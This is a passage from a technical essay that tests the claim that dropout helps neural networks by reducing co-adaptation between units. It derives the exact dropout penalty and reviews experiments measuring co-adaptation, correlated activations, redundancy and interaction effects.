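The second possibility seems more likely, and it is consistent with the original reasoning, in which co-adaptation is harmful because of accidental patterns in a limited sample. When nearly every example is new, combinations of units that fit only accidental patterns soon stop being useful. The combinations that last are those that work on fresh data, so preventing them lowers accuracy. We can therefore keep the claim that reducing co-adaptation helps if we limit it to networks that have the capacity to fit the accidental patterns in their sample and see that sample often enough to do so.

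With this condition the claim agrees with most of the results, but everything it now predicts also follows from a more ordinary explanation. Any method that limits how closely a network fits its training set should help when the network is overfitting and hurt when it is not. Max-norm, weight decay and noisy tokens all helped in the experiments above without dropping any hidden units.

Dropout beat weight decay in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, but they tried weight decay only up to 0.5, and their results were still improving at that point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tuned weight decay much more thoroughly for models trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens. The best values were between 0.8 and 3.2, and for their largest models about 30 times the usual 0.1. Their models had more weights for each token of text, so the best value for Gao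 and colleagues may be lower, but stronger weight decay might still have matched dropout. The MNIST comparison, in which Srivastava and colleagues tuned every method on validation data, is better evidence that dropout adds something, though it does not identify what.

Early dropout poses a different difficulty because it improves test accuracy while lowering the training loss. A method that worked only by breaking up combinations fitted to the training set should make that set harder to fit. Early dropout might instead steer the network away from bad combinations before they form, so that the better ones it finds later fit both old and new data. Testing this would require more than error rates. It would require measuring co-adaptation in the trained networks, preferably in pairs that fit their training data equally well, so that a difference in test risk could not come from a difference in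 fit.

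## The penalty that dropout adds to the training loss

The dropout penalty is the amount by which the dropout objective exceeds the training risk. In the three-unit network, the penalty was 9. A short calculation gives the exact penalty for a network with one hidden layer and squared loss. We can then compare the co-adaptation argument with what dropout training minimises.

### Deriving the penalty

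In a network with N hidden units and one output, let aⱼ(x) be the output of hidden unit j on input x and uⱼ its outgoing weight. The full network outputs f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼaⱼ(x). Dropout multiplies each term of this sum by bⱼ = mⱼ/(1−p), which has mean 1 and variance p/(1−p).

1. Because each bⱼ averages 1, the subnetwork's output Σⱼ bⱼuⱼaⱼ(x) averages f(x) over the masks.
2. For any random number Z and fixed y, the average of (y − Z)² is (y − average of Z)² plus the variance of Z. The average squared error of the subnetworks is therefore (y − f(x))² plus the variance of their output.
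3. The masks are independent, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, p/(1−p) · Σⱼ uⱼ²aⱼ(x)².
4. Averaging over the n training examples gives the result:

dropout objective = training risk + p/(1−p) · Σⱼ uⱼ² · (1/n) Σᵢ aⱼ(xᵢ)².

The last factor is the unit's mean squared activation. If the network has several outputs, uⱼ² becomes the sum of the squares of the unit's outgoing weights. Arora and colleagues prove the formula in this form, following several earlier papers. In the three-unit network, the contributions were 2, 2 and −1, with p/(1−p) equal to 1, so the penalty is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, which matches the table of masks. From here on, λ stands for p/(1−p), the odds of dropping a unit.

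Each term in the penalty depends on only one unit. Co-adaptation is a relation between units, so in this setting dropout can affect it only indirectly, by limiting the size of each unit's contribution while the training risk keeps the sum of the contributions near the correct answer.

The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the multipliers. Any independent noise with mean 1 and variance p/(1−p) would therefore give the same objective, including Gaussian noise, which never removes a unit. Srivastava and colleagues tried Gaussian noise in deeper classification networks, where the equivalence is only approximate. It did at least as well as dropout, with test errors of 0.95 against 1.08 per cent on MNIST and 12.5 against 12.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, so adding noise to a unit's partners seems to work as well as removing them.

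The formula is exact only for squared loss with dropout in the last hidden layer. If dropout acts below a further non-linear layer, the subnetworks no longer average to the full network, and the penalty can be negative, as a later section shows. The formula also describes only the training objective, not the steps taken to minimize it. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there is still little theory about these steps, whose noise matters at practical learning rates.

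### Two units and one training example

Suppose there is one training example with the correct answer 1, the drop rate is one half, and two hidden units contribute c₁ and c₂. The dropout objective is

(1 − c₁ − c₂)² + c₁² + c₂².

| Contributions | Full network's output | Training risk | Penalty | Dropout objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −9 | 1 | 0 | 181 | 181 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
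| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

We can check the first row by computing the error under each mask. The four subnetworks output 2, 20, −18 and 0, with squared errors of 1, 361, 361 and 1, which average 181.

The first three networks fit the example perfectly, so ordinary training does not favor any of them. With dropout, the first has a much higher training loss than the second. Its unit that contributes −9 is useful only because the other overshoots by 9, which is the kind of dependence the co-adaptation argument describes. The penalty would also be 181 for contributions of 10 and 9, which do not cancel, so it measures the size of the contributions rather than cancellation itself. But when the total has to stay near 1, contributions can be large only if they cancel, so limiting their size also limits cancellation, and to this extent the mathematics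 supports the co-adaptation argument.

The change from the second row to the third does not involve co-adaptation in the original sense, where a unit needs particular partners to be useful. In the second row, one unit produces the whole output and does not depend on any other. In the third, either unit alone would reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.25. Yet the penalty is twice as large in the second row as in the third.

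### Copies and width

The same calculation works for N units. If S is the sum of their contributions cⱼ, setting the derivative of (1 − S)² + Σⱼ cⱼ² with respect to cⱼ to zero gives cⱼ = 1 − S. Since 1 − S is the same for every unit, all the contributions are equal at the optimum, and S = N(1 − S). Each unit therefore contributes 1/(N+1), the full network outputs N/(N+1), and the dropout objective is (N+1)/(N+1)² = 1/(N+1).

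| Hidden units | Contribution of each | Full network's output | Dropout objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

Copying lowers the penalty even when there is more than one example to learn. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if N numbers add up to f(x), their squares add up to at least f(x)²/N, with equality only when the numbers are all the same. The penalty for a given function divided between N units is therefore lowest when every unit contributes the same amount on every input. Most functions are too complicated for a single ReLU unit, so a real network cannot reach this minimum and still fit its data. However, any pressure on the units to differ comes from the training risk, not the penalty.

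This conflicts with the remark by Srivastava and colleagues that copying units would be a poor defence against dropout. *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues, 2017) shows that replacing every unit with two copies, each with its incoming and outgoing weights divided by √2, halves the penalty without changing the function. Repeating this step brings the penalty as close to zero as we like.

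At a fixed drop rate, the penalty therefore shrinks as the layer widens, and a layer with ten times as many units can compute the same function with a tenth of the penalty. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes this as a defect, because dropout at a fixed rate does not limit the number of units and favours large numbers of them.

### Linear and logistic regression

In linear regression with dropout on the inputs, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, the inputs take the place of the hidden units, and the penalty is λ Σⱼ wⱼ² · (mean of xⱼ²). Without the last factor, this would be the penalty in ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the squared error. The factor makes the penalty independent of the units of measurement. If we record a length in centimetres instead of metres, xⱼ becomes a hundred times larger and wⱼ a hundred times smaller, so the dropout penalty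 stays the same, whereas the ridge penalty changes.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) extended the result to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. These models compute a score z = Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ and have the loss A(z) − yz, where y is the correct answer and A is a convex function. For logistic regression, A(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Dropout leaves the average of yz unchanged, so the penalty is the average of A over the noisy scores, minus A(z). It is never negative, because A is convex. The penalty does not depend on y, so Wager and colleagues could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which consistently improved their text classifiers.

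A second-order Taylor expansion of A gives the approximate penalty for one example:

½ · A″(z) · λ Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ².

For linear regression A″ is 1, which gives the scaled ridge penalty again. For logistic regression it is q(1−q), where q is the predicted probability of a positive outcome. This is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0.0099 when q is 0.01 or 0.99, so large weights add little to the penalty where they lead to confident predictions. A feature's weight adds nothing on examples where the feature is zero. Dropout should therefore suit features that are rare but informative, such as unusual words in a document.

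Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4 per cent of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. They trained each method on 75 examples with its best settings and averaged the results over 100 runs. Among test examples with an active informative feature, dropout classified 73 per cent correctly and ordinary squared-weight regularisation 66 per cent. Over all test examples, most of which had no active informative feature, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent.

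They add in a footnote that dropout favours only those rare and informative features that are "positively co-adapted with other features", so that the model is confident whenever such a feature is active. The exact penalties below, calculated without the Taylor approximation, show how this happens for one example with a drop rate of one half and features with the value 1.

| Weights of the active features | Score | Penalty |
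|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 1.15 |

Under squared loss, a second feature would add its own penalty to the total. Here, a second feature that agrees with the first lowers the total penalty, because the prediction stays confident if dropout removes either one. A second feature that opposes the first raises it almost fourfold. The penalty still discourages features that cancel each other, but it encourages features that support the same prediction. Whether this counts as less co-adaptation depends on how the term is defined.

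### Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm

The film-rating model of the previous section is a case of matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by a product UVᵀ. If U and V have N columns each, the product is the sum of N matrices uₖvₖᵀ, one for each hidden unit. Applying the variance formula to every entry and adding up gives the penalty

λ Σₖ ‖uₖ‖² ‖vₖ‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Cavazza and colleagues confirmed numerically that training with random masks tracks this deterministic objective.

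Many pairs U and V have the same product, and the penalty selects among them. To see what it does to the product itself, we need the singular values. Every matrix is a weighted sum of simple, mutually orthogonal patterns, each of them one column multiplied by one row. The weights are the singular values, and their sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖M‖∗. Two inequalities link it to the penalty. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the penalty is at least (λ/N)(Σₖ ‖uₖ‖‖vₖ‖)². The sum in brackets is at least ‖UVᵀ‖∗, because each uₖvₖᵀ has the nuclear norm ‖uₖ‖‖vₖ‖ and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Hence

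penalty ≥ (λ/N) ‖UVᵀ‖∗².

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal proved in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) that for every product of the right size, some choice of U and V reaches this bound, so the two sides are equal at the optimum. The same holds for a linear network with one hidden layer if its inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Adding the squared nuclear norm to a squared error reduces every singular value of the solution by the same amount and sets those smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the matrix has singular values 5 and 1, there are two units, and the drop rate is one half. If each unit learned a different pattern, the lowest possible objective would be 13. The minimum over all solutions is 9.33, where the first singular value shrinks to 3.33, the second becomes zero, and each unit carries an identical half of the first pattern. The weaker pattern reappears only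 with five or more units. Copying therefore minimizes the objective here even when units are scarce, which is where the comparison with replica codes should have applied.

Because the bound contains λ/N, the odds of dropping a unit must rise in proportion to N to keep the regularisation equally strong. Cavazza and colleagues proposed setting the drop rate this way. On a noisy 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10, their rule recovered the correct rank, while a fixed drop rate of 0.1 had little effect on the rank.

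The film-rating experiment gives a further check. In that setting, Arora and colleagues derived the same penalty with a weighted nuclear norm, which weights each row and column by how often its ratings appear. The best drop rate at size 30 was 0.1, or odds of 0.111. Scaling those odds with the size predicts the best rates at the larger sizes.

| Factorisation size | Predicted best drop rate | Best of the rates tested |
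|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 (starting point) | 0.1 |
| 70 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 110 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 150 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 190 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

The match is good, but the test is coarse because Arora and colleagues tried only four rates, and neighbouring rates often gave almost the same error.

At the optimum, ‖uₖ‖‖vₖ‖ is the same for every unit, and Mianjy and colleagues call such a network equalised. They regard this as akin to preventing co-adaptation, because no small group of units dominates. Arora and colleagues similarly argue that dropout breaks co-adaptation in ReLU networks by favouring nearly equal contributions. This differs from the original idea of co-adaptation. If co-adaptation means unequal contributions, then contributions of 10 and −9 show hardly any, because they are nearly equal in size, while contributions of 1 and 0 show as much as two units can. Under the original definition,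 the first pair is strongly co-adapted and the second hardly at all.

### The path norm in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the mean squared activation in the penalty depends on the incoming weights vⱼ. Suppose that x and −x are equally likely and that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The weighted sum vⱼ·x then has a mean square of ‖vⱼ‖², and the ReLU removes exactly half of it by setting the negative values to zero. The expected penalty is

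(λ/2) Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² ‖vⱼ‖².

Multiplied out, this is a sum over all paths from an input through a hidden unit to an output, where each path adds the product of its two squared weights. The square root of such a sum is the path norm, which theorists already used to measure the complexity of networks. Real data seldom meet these conditions (pixel values, for instance, are never negative), so the formula must then keep the measured activations.

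The path norm differs from weight decay, which adds up the squared weights themselves. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, a ReLU network computes the same function and the dropout penalty stays the same, but weight decay changes. If we split a unit into two copies with all weights divided by √2, weight decay stays the same and the dropout penalty halves, so only dropout favours copies.

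A small dropout penalty does not guarantee small weights. Arora and colleagues prove that a unit's activation can be small even when its incoming weight vector is arbitrarily long, if the vector points in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Generalisation bounds based on the penalty must account for such weights.

### Deep linear networks with one output

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no non-linearity. It can only compute a linear function f(x) = w·x, however many layers it has, but the computation can be spread across its hidden units in many ways. In *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Mianjy and Arora (2019) worked out how dropout in all the hidden layers affects such a network.

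With one output, every unit in a layer can carry an equal share of the same function, which is the arrangement with the lowest penalty. Dropout then multiplies the output by the average of the N multipliers bⱼ in each layer. That average has mean 1 and variance λ/N, so its mean square is 1 + λ/N. The layers drop units independently, so for hidden layers with N₁, N₂, … units, the mean square of the noisy output is f(x)² times

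1 + ν = (1 + λ/N₁)(1 + λ/N₂)⋯

The penalty is therefore ν times the average of f(x)² over the training examples. It grows with depth and the drop rate and shrinks with width. In simulations, Mianjy and Arora trained a network with five hidden layers of five units each, and dropout quickly brought it close to this equal division.

Dropout training thus minimises the average of (y − w·x)² + ν(w·x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives the ordinary least-squares solution divided by 1 + ν. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so their proportions do not change. At a drop rate of one half, the weights shrink by 0.3 per cent with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and by 60 per cent with five hidden layers of five units.

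Mianjy and Arora correctly describe this as a link between dropout and ridge regression, but for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, ridge regression also only shrinks all the weights equally. With correlated inputs, ridge regression changes the proportions between the weights, while dropout in the hidden layers still does not. This matters most when there are more weights than training examples, because many different linear functions then fit the training data perfectly, and some do much better than others on new examples. The dropout penalty depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so it is the same for all of these functions and does not favor the better ones. Arora and colleagues conclude that the rescaling does not seem useful in any meaningful way.

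Here the second step of the co-adaptation argument holds but gives almost no support to the third. At the optimum, no unit cancels another or depends on a particular partner, yet the network's predictions are those of ordinary least squares, only slightly smaller in magnitude.

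## Measuring co-adaptation inside trained networks

The dropout penalty affects the dependence between units only indirectly. To find out whether dropout reduces this dependence in an ordinary network, researchers have to train networks with and without dropout and compare them. Several groups have done this, but they measured quite different things and called them all co-adaptation.

### Pictures of learned features

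Srivastava and colleagues compared two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on the MNIST digits. Both had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and one was trained with dropout at p = 0.5. Each hidden unit has one incoming weight for every pixel, so we can draw its weights as an image of the pattern that excites it. The units trained with dropout appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots, while no single unit trained without it seemed to detect anything meaningful. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations, and that this is probably the main reason it lowers generalisation error.

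The second half of that conclusion does not follow, because the two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test images. Even if the features learned without dropout were co-adapted, they worked about as well on new digits as the features learned with dropout.

The pictures are also weak evidence of co-adaptation. They show what a unit responds to, but the original definition is about whether the unit is still useful when particular other units are missing. A clean stroke detector can increase the error if it loses a partner that cancels part of its output, while a unit whose pattern is hard to interpret can reduce the error whichever other units are present.

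Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, repeated the experiment and found that the pictures depend on the starting weights. With weights drawn from a common uniform distribution, the features learned without dropout looked like noise, as in the original pictures. With weights drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, they showed faint outlines of digits. For a unit with 784 inputs, the uniform distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so its starting weights are about 36 times larger. Part of the noise may be left over from these starting weights. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weights have a gradient of zero and keep their random starting values unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks them.

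### Sparser activations

The two original autoencoders also differed in how strongly their units responded. On a batch of test images, the average activation was close to 2.0 without dropout and about 0.7 with it. Most activations in the dropout network were at or near zero and very few were high, while a large share of those in the other network were well above zero. Srivastava and colleagues describe this sparsity as a side effect of dropout.

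The fall in the average is hard to interpret because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can shrink its activation without changing the network's output or the dropout penalty. The peak at zero is more informative because rescaling cannot turn a positive activation into zero. When fewer units are active on each image, there are fewer possible combinations of many specific units. The active units could still depend on each other, though, since the pair in the previous section that contributed 10 and −9 requires only two active units.

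### An index of how evenly units contribute

Arora and colleagues proposed a number in place of pictures. For a network with N hidden units and one output, they define the flow of unit j as its absolute outgoing weight times its root-mean-square activation:

ψⱼ = |uⱼ| · √(mean of aⱼ(x)²).

The flow measures how much the unit typically contributes to the output. The index is the sum of the flows divided by the square root of the width times their Euclidean norm:

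φ = Σⱼ ψⱼ / (√N · √(Σⱼ ψⱼ²)).

If four units each have a flow of 1, the sum is 4, the norm is 2 and √N is 2, so the index is 4/(2 × 2) = 1. If one of the four has a flow of 1 and the others have 0, the sum and the norm are both 1 and the index is 1/2. The index ranges from 1/√N, when only one unit contributes, to 1, when all units contribute equally. Arora and colleagues interpret a low value as strong co-adaptation.

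They computed the index for the networks they had trained to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, at drop rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and at a range of widths. The index rose with the drop rate. Gradient descent without dropout also moved towards even flows, and its index approached the index for dropout as the layer widened. The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

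The effect of the drop rate is what the penalty predicts. The penalty for a network with one hidden layer is λ Σⱼ ψⱼ², which we can rewrite in terms of the index as

penalty = λ (Σⱼ ψⱼ)² / (N φ²).

For a given total flow, halving the index quadruples the penalty, so dropout training raises the index almost by construction. The experiment confirms that gradient descent finds solutions with a higher index, but it isn't independent evidence that the units have stopped relying on one another.

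The result for plain gradient descent is a problem for the co-adaptation argument, because if uneven flows are co-adaptation, ordinary training already avoids much of what dropout is supposed to prevent. Flows can also be fairly even before training begins. In a wide layer whose units have similar activations, outgoing weights drawn from a normal distribution give an index of √(2/π), or about 0.80. The index also doesn't account for the whole difference in generalisation. The two indices became closer as the networks widened, but a higher drop rate still went with a smaller generalisation gap at every width.

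The larger problem is that units can contribute evenly and still be co-adapted in the original sense, as the pair 10 and −9 showed. The table quantifies this mismatch for two units on a single example whose correct answer is 1.

| Contributions | Index | Squared error with only the first unit | Squared error with only the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 and −9 | 0.999 | 81 | 100 |
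| 1 and 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 1 |

With no units, the squared error would be 1. In the second row, each unit without its partner gives a much larger error, yet the index is 19/(√2 × √181) ≈ 0.999. The index also averages over examples, so it cannot distinguish units that are always active together from units that are never active on the same example. A measure closer to the original definition would compare how much a unit reduces the error with and without certain other units present.

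### Penalising correlated activations

Cogswell and colleagues used another stand-in for co-adaptation, the covariance between the activations of every pair of units in a layer. They argue that units which rely on one another become highly correlated. The covariance is positive if two units tend to be strongly active on the same examples, negative if one tends to be active when the other is not, and near zero if their activations have no linear relation. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, dropout and additional training data each reduced both the covariances and the gap between training and validation accuracy.

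To find out whether the covariances cause overfitting, they added a penalty called DeCov to the training loss. If Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between units i and j over a batch of examples, the penalty is

DeCov = ½ Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j.

The covariance penalty leaves out each unit's own variance, so in principle a unit can vary by any amount if the others do not vary with it. Training with the penalty tests the claim that less co-adapted units generalise better, because it changes the units directly, without dropout's noise and family of subnetworks.

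Their most targeted experiment used pairs of MNIST digits placed side by side, and a network had to classify both at once. In the training data, whenever the left digit was between 0 and 4, the right digit was between 5 and 9. The test data had no such link, so a network that used the left digit to predict the digit on the right would make mistakes. The table gives test accuracy for this and three other tasks, with training accuracy in brackets.

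| Task | Neither method | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired digits (right digit) | 96.75% (100.00%) | 97.39% (99.99%) | 97.99% (99.99%) | 97.81% (99.99%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.24% (100.00%) | 77.45% (99.10%) | 79.72% (88.78%) | 79.75% (87.78%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52% (99.77%) | 43.55% (87.35%) | 40.34% (77.92%) | 45.10% (72.53%) |
| ImageNet (Network in Network) | 58.67% (71.68%) | 58.95% (71.32%) | 58.85% (68.33%) | 59.08% (68.28%) |

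On the paired digits, all four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so differences in fit are unlikely to explain the differences in test accuracy. DeCov cut the error rate on the right digit from 3.25 to 2.01 per cent, more than dropout did, while a tuned weight decay did not help. This is good evidence that breaking links between features can improve generalisation when those links reflect a pattern specific to the training sample. But Cogswell and colleagues built that pattern into the data, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary data sets contain one of similar strength.

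On the photographs, DeCov also limited how well the network fitted its training data. On CIFAR-10 it beat dropout by more than two points of test accuracy but lost ten points of training accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than dropout (37.58 points against 43.80) but a lower test accuracy, so there it limited the fit too much.

The clearest evidence against reduced covariance as the explanation of dropout's success comes from AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. DeCov lowered the covariances in this network far more than dropout did, but dropout alone usually gave the best validation accuracy, a couple of percentage points above DeCov at the higher image resolutions. If dropout worked by reducing covariance, DeCov should have done at least as well. When Cogswell and colleagues took networks trained with dropout and continued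 training them with DeCov, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They suggest that the penalty may work against the activations that dropout produces. The two methods also produced visibly different features in the digit autoencoder, where DeCov had a significantly lower reconstruction error.

Covariance also depends on the scale of the activations, which makes it a weaker measure of co-adaptation. If all the activations in a layer shrank in proportion, so that their average fell from 2.0 to 0.7 as in the first autoencoders, the covariances would fall to 12 per cent of their former size and the DeCov penalty to 1.5 per cent, although the units would be exactly as correlated as before. A correlation coefficient divides out the scale, so it would separate decorrelation from shrinkage. The difference matters because the dropout penalty in simple networks favours copies of a unit, which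 are perfectly correlated. If the penalty has the same effect in larger networks, a fall in covariance under dropout would more plausibly come from smaller activations than from less correlated units.

Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Dropout*, also measured covariance, but over random draws of the noise for a fixed input, so their measure concerns the noise that units share. They replaced dropout's zeros and ones with random multipliers from a continuous range and found covariances closer to zero and a lower error rate on MNIST (0.96 per cent with uniform multipliers, against 1.06 per cent with dropout). But a uniform multiplier between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, while dropout's has a variance of 1/4, so by their formula for a linear layer, the covariance would be three times smaller even with identical weights.

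### Co-adaptation between layers

Units in different layers can also depend on one another. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested for dependence between successive layers of an eight-layer convolutional network.

1. They trained the network on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 645,000 images, and it reached a validation accuracy of 62.5 per cent.
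2. They kept the first n layers and froze their weights.
3. They gave the layers above new random weights and trained only those, on the same images.

The frozen layers came from a network that had already learned this task, so a good set of upper layers existed for them. With one or two layers frozen, retraining the upper layers restored the original accuracy. With three to six frozen, accuracy stayed below that level, and the drop was largest at four and five. With seven frozen, accuracy was nearly back to normal. The drop disappeared when Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning too. They conclude that the middle layers contained "fragile co-adapted features", which gradient descent could find only by training the layers together.

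This network used dropout in layers 6 and 7, the fully connected layers before the output layer. Accuracy therefore fell most where the units just below the cut had trained without dropout, and nearly recovered where they had trained with it. We would expect this if dropout prevented units from depending on particular partners. But layers 1 and 2 had no dropout either, and accuracy recovered fully there. Yosinski and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the near recovery at layers 6 and 7, which is that only one or two layers remain to be relearned. They did not train a version without dropout, which would have been the way to decide between the two explanations.

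Their result is harder to reconcile with the claim that co-adaptation harms generalisation. Layers that had adapted to each other were more accurate on validation images, which the network had not trained on, than layers that had not. In a separate experiment on all 1,000 classes, raising the number of training images per class from 1,000 to 1,300 improved accuracy only from 54.1 to 55.2 per cent, from which they infer that the network was overfitting only slightly. When data are plentiful, then, co-adapted features can be part of a solution that generalises.

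### Copies and the number of features

The penalty favours redundant copies, which Liu, Bauer and Manning proposed as the reason models trained with dropout were harder to edit. More direct evidence comes from work on polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), Simon Marshall and Jan Kirchner showed in 2024 that dropout makes units polysemantic through redundancy. A feature that occupies only one unit disappears whenever dropout removes that unit, so the network spreads each feature over several units, and each unit comes to hold parts of several features.

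Bereska and colleagues asked how dropout affects the number of features a layer can represent. Counting the layer's units does not give this number, because a layer may represent more features than it has units, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. This is called superposition.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations. This second network learns a large dictionary of patterns, each of which can extend across many units, and rewrites every set of activations as a sum of a few of them.
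2. For each pattern i, they calculated its share pᵢ of the total activation over many examples.
3. They defined the number of effective features as F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of these shares.

Four patterns with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, F is only about 1.2, so rare and weak features count for little. A feature that the network copies into five units can still be a single pattern in the dictionary, so copying need not raise the count.

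They applied the measure to small networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 units. Each input had 12 bits in three groups of four, with a signal that selected one group. The network had to decide whether the number of ones in that group was odd or even. As the drop rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half. The fall was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

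Bereska and colleagues propose that redundant copies use up capacity and leave room for fewer different features, which hurts a narrow layer most. Srivastava and colleagues had this loss in mind when they called copying a poor solution, and if the explanation is right, it actually occurred in these networks. The explanation agrees with the penalty and with Marshall and Kirchner's finding, but Bereska and colleagues did not test it by looking for the copies, and they describe the experiment as exploratory. The feature count also depends on the sparse autoencoder's settings, so it can be used to compare networks measured in the same way, but not as a literal number of features.

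If they are right, a unit trained with dropout may well depend less on any particular partner, because other units carry the same information. That would satisfy the original definition of reduced co-adaptation, but without the varied, individually useful features that dropout's inventors expected. In this experiment, the networks' accuracy fell along with the number of features. The task is unusually hard for dropout, since the answer depends on all four bits and any three of them give no information about it. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the networks discard their less essential features, but the loss of accuracy suggests that some of those features were essential.

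## Dropout and interactions among many inputs or units

Hinton and colleagues defined co-adaptation as a unit's need for several specific partners, but the measures in the previous section do not count how many partners a unit needs. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, focus on that number and treat most co-adaptations as interaction effects. An interaction effect of order k is a part of a function that depends on k variables together and that no smaller group of them can explain. They argue that dropout reduces overfitting because it weakens these effects more as k grows.

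### Splitting a function into interactions

Take two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the function AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. It looks like a pure interaction, but one input alone already helps to predict the output, which averages 0.5 when that input is 1 and 0 when it is 0. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, split the function into separate parts:

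AND(x₁, x₂) = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25 · D(x₁, x₂),

where D is 1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they are equal. The constant is the average output, the two middle terms are main effects, which depend on one input each, and the last term is the interaction. The last three terms each take only the values 0.25 and −0.25, so each accounts for a third of the variance, and AND is two-thirds main effects. OR has the same main effects and the same interaction with the opposite sign. D, on the other hand, is a pure interaction, because one input alone gives no information about it.

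The general method, the functional ANOVA, writes any function as a sum of parts f_u, one for each group u of variables. Each part is uncorrelated with every function of fewer variables from its group. The split depends on the data as well as the function. For example, the product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction if the inputs are independent and average zero. If the two inputs are nearly always equal, the product is close to x₁², and one variable explains almost all of it.

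### What survives a random mask

Suppose a function is the product of k inputs, and dropout sets each input to zero with probability p. The product is zero unless all k inputs are kept, which happens with probability (1−p)ᵏ. At a drop rate of one half, the product's average over the masks is therefore 50 per cent of its full value for one input, 25 per cent for two, 12.5 per cent for three and 6.25 per cent for four. Lengerich and colleagues report 12.5 per cent for four inputs, but their formula gives 6.25.

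Their theorem extends the calculation to any function F of the inputs:

average of F over the masks = Σ_u [(1−p)^|u| · f_u + a_u],

where |u| is the number of variables in group u. The leftover a_u comes from the masks that remove only some of the group, or all of it. It is zero for products, which vanish when any input is missing, but not in general. At p = 0.5, for example, D averages −1 over the masks if both inputs are 0, and 0 for the other three inputs. That is the OR function minus 1. The pure interaction has kept a quarter of its size, as the theorem requires, but it has also produced main effects that were not there before. Lengerich and colleagues state that the leftover averages zero over the inputs, but here it averages −0.25.

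Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, split the function differently and found a version with no leftover. They define a group's contribution as what having all its members present adds to the contributions of its smaller subgroups. Random masking then multiplies the contribution of every group of k by exactly (1−p)ᵏ. Under this definition, AND is entirely a contribution of the pair, since it gives 0 unless both inputs are present. This is closer to the original idea of co-adaptation, which concerned whether a unit's partners are present, not how much variance fewer variables could explain.

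The theorem covers only a fixed function applied to damaged inputs, whereas a network in training adjusts its weights to predict the original labels from damaged inputs. It also omits the usual rescaling of surviving inputs by 1/(1−p), which makes a surviving product of k inputs (1−p)⁻ᵏ times larger. This exactly offsets the product's lower chance of survival, so its average does not shrink.

The factor returns when we look at what training minimises. Suppose the correct answer is the product of k inputs, and the model predicts c times that product. With rescaled dropout and squared loss, the dropout objective is proportional to

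(1 − c)² + c² · ((1−p)⁻ᵏ − 1).

The second term is the variance that the masks add, and the minimum is at c = (1−p)ᵏ. With four inputs and p = 0.5, the best coefficient is 6.25 per cent of the true one. This shrinkage comes from the masks rather than the sample, so more data would not correct it.

### Gradients and hidden units

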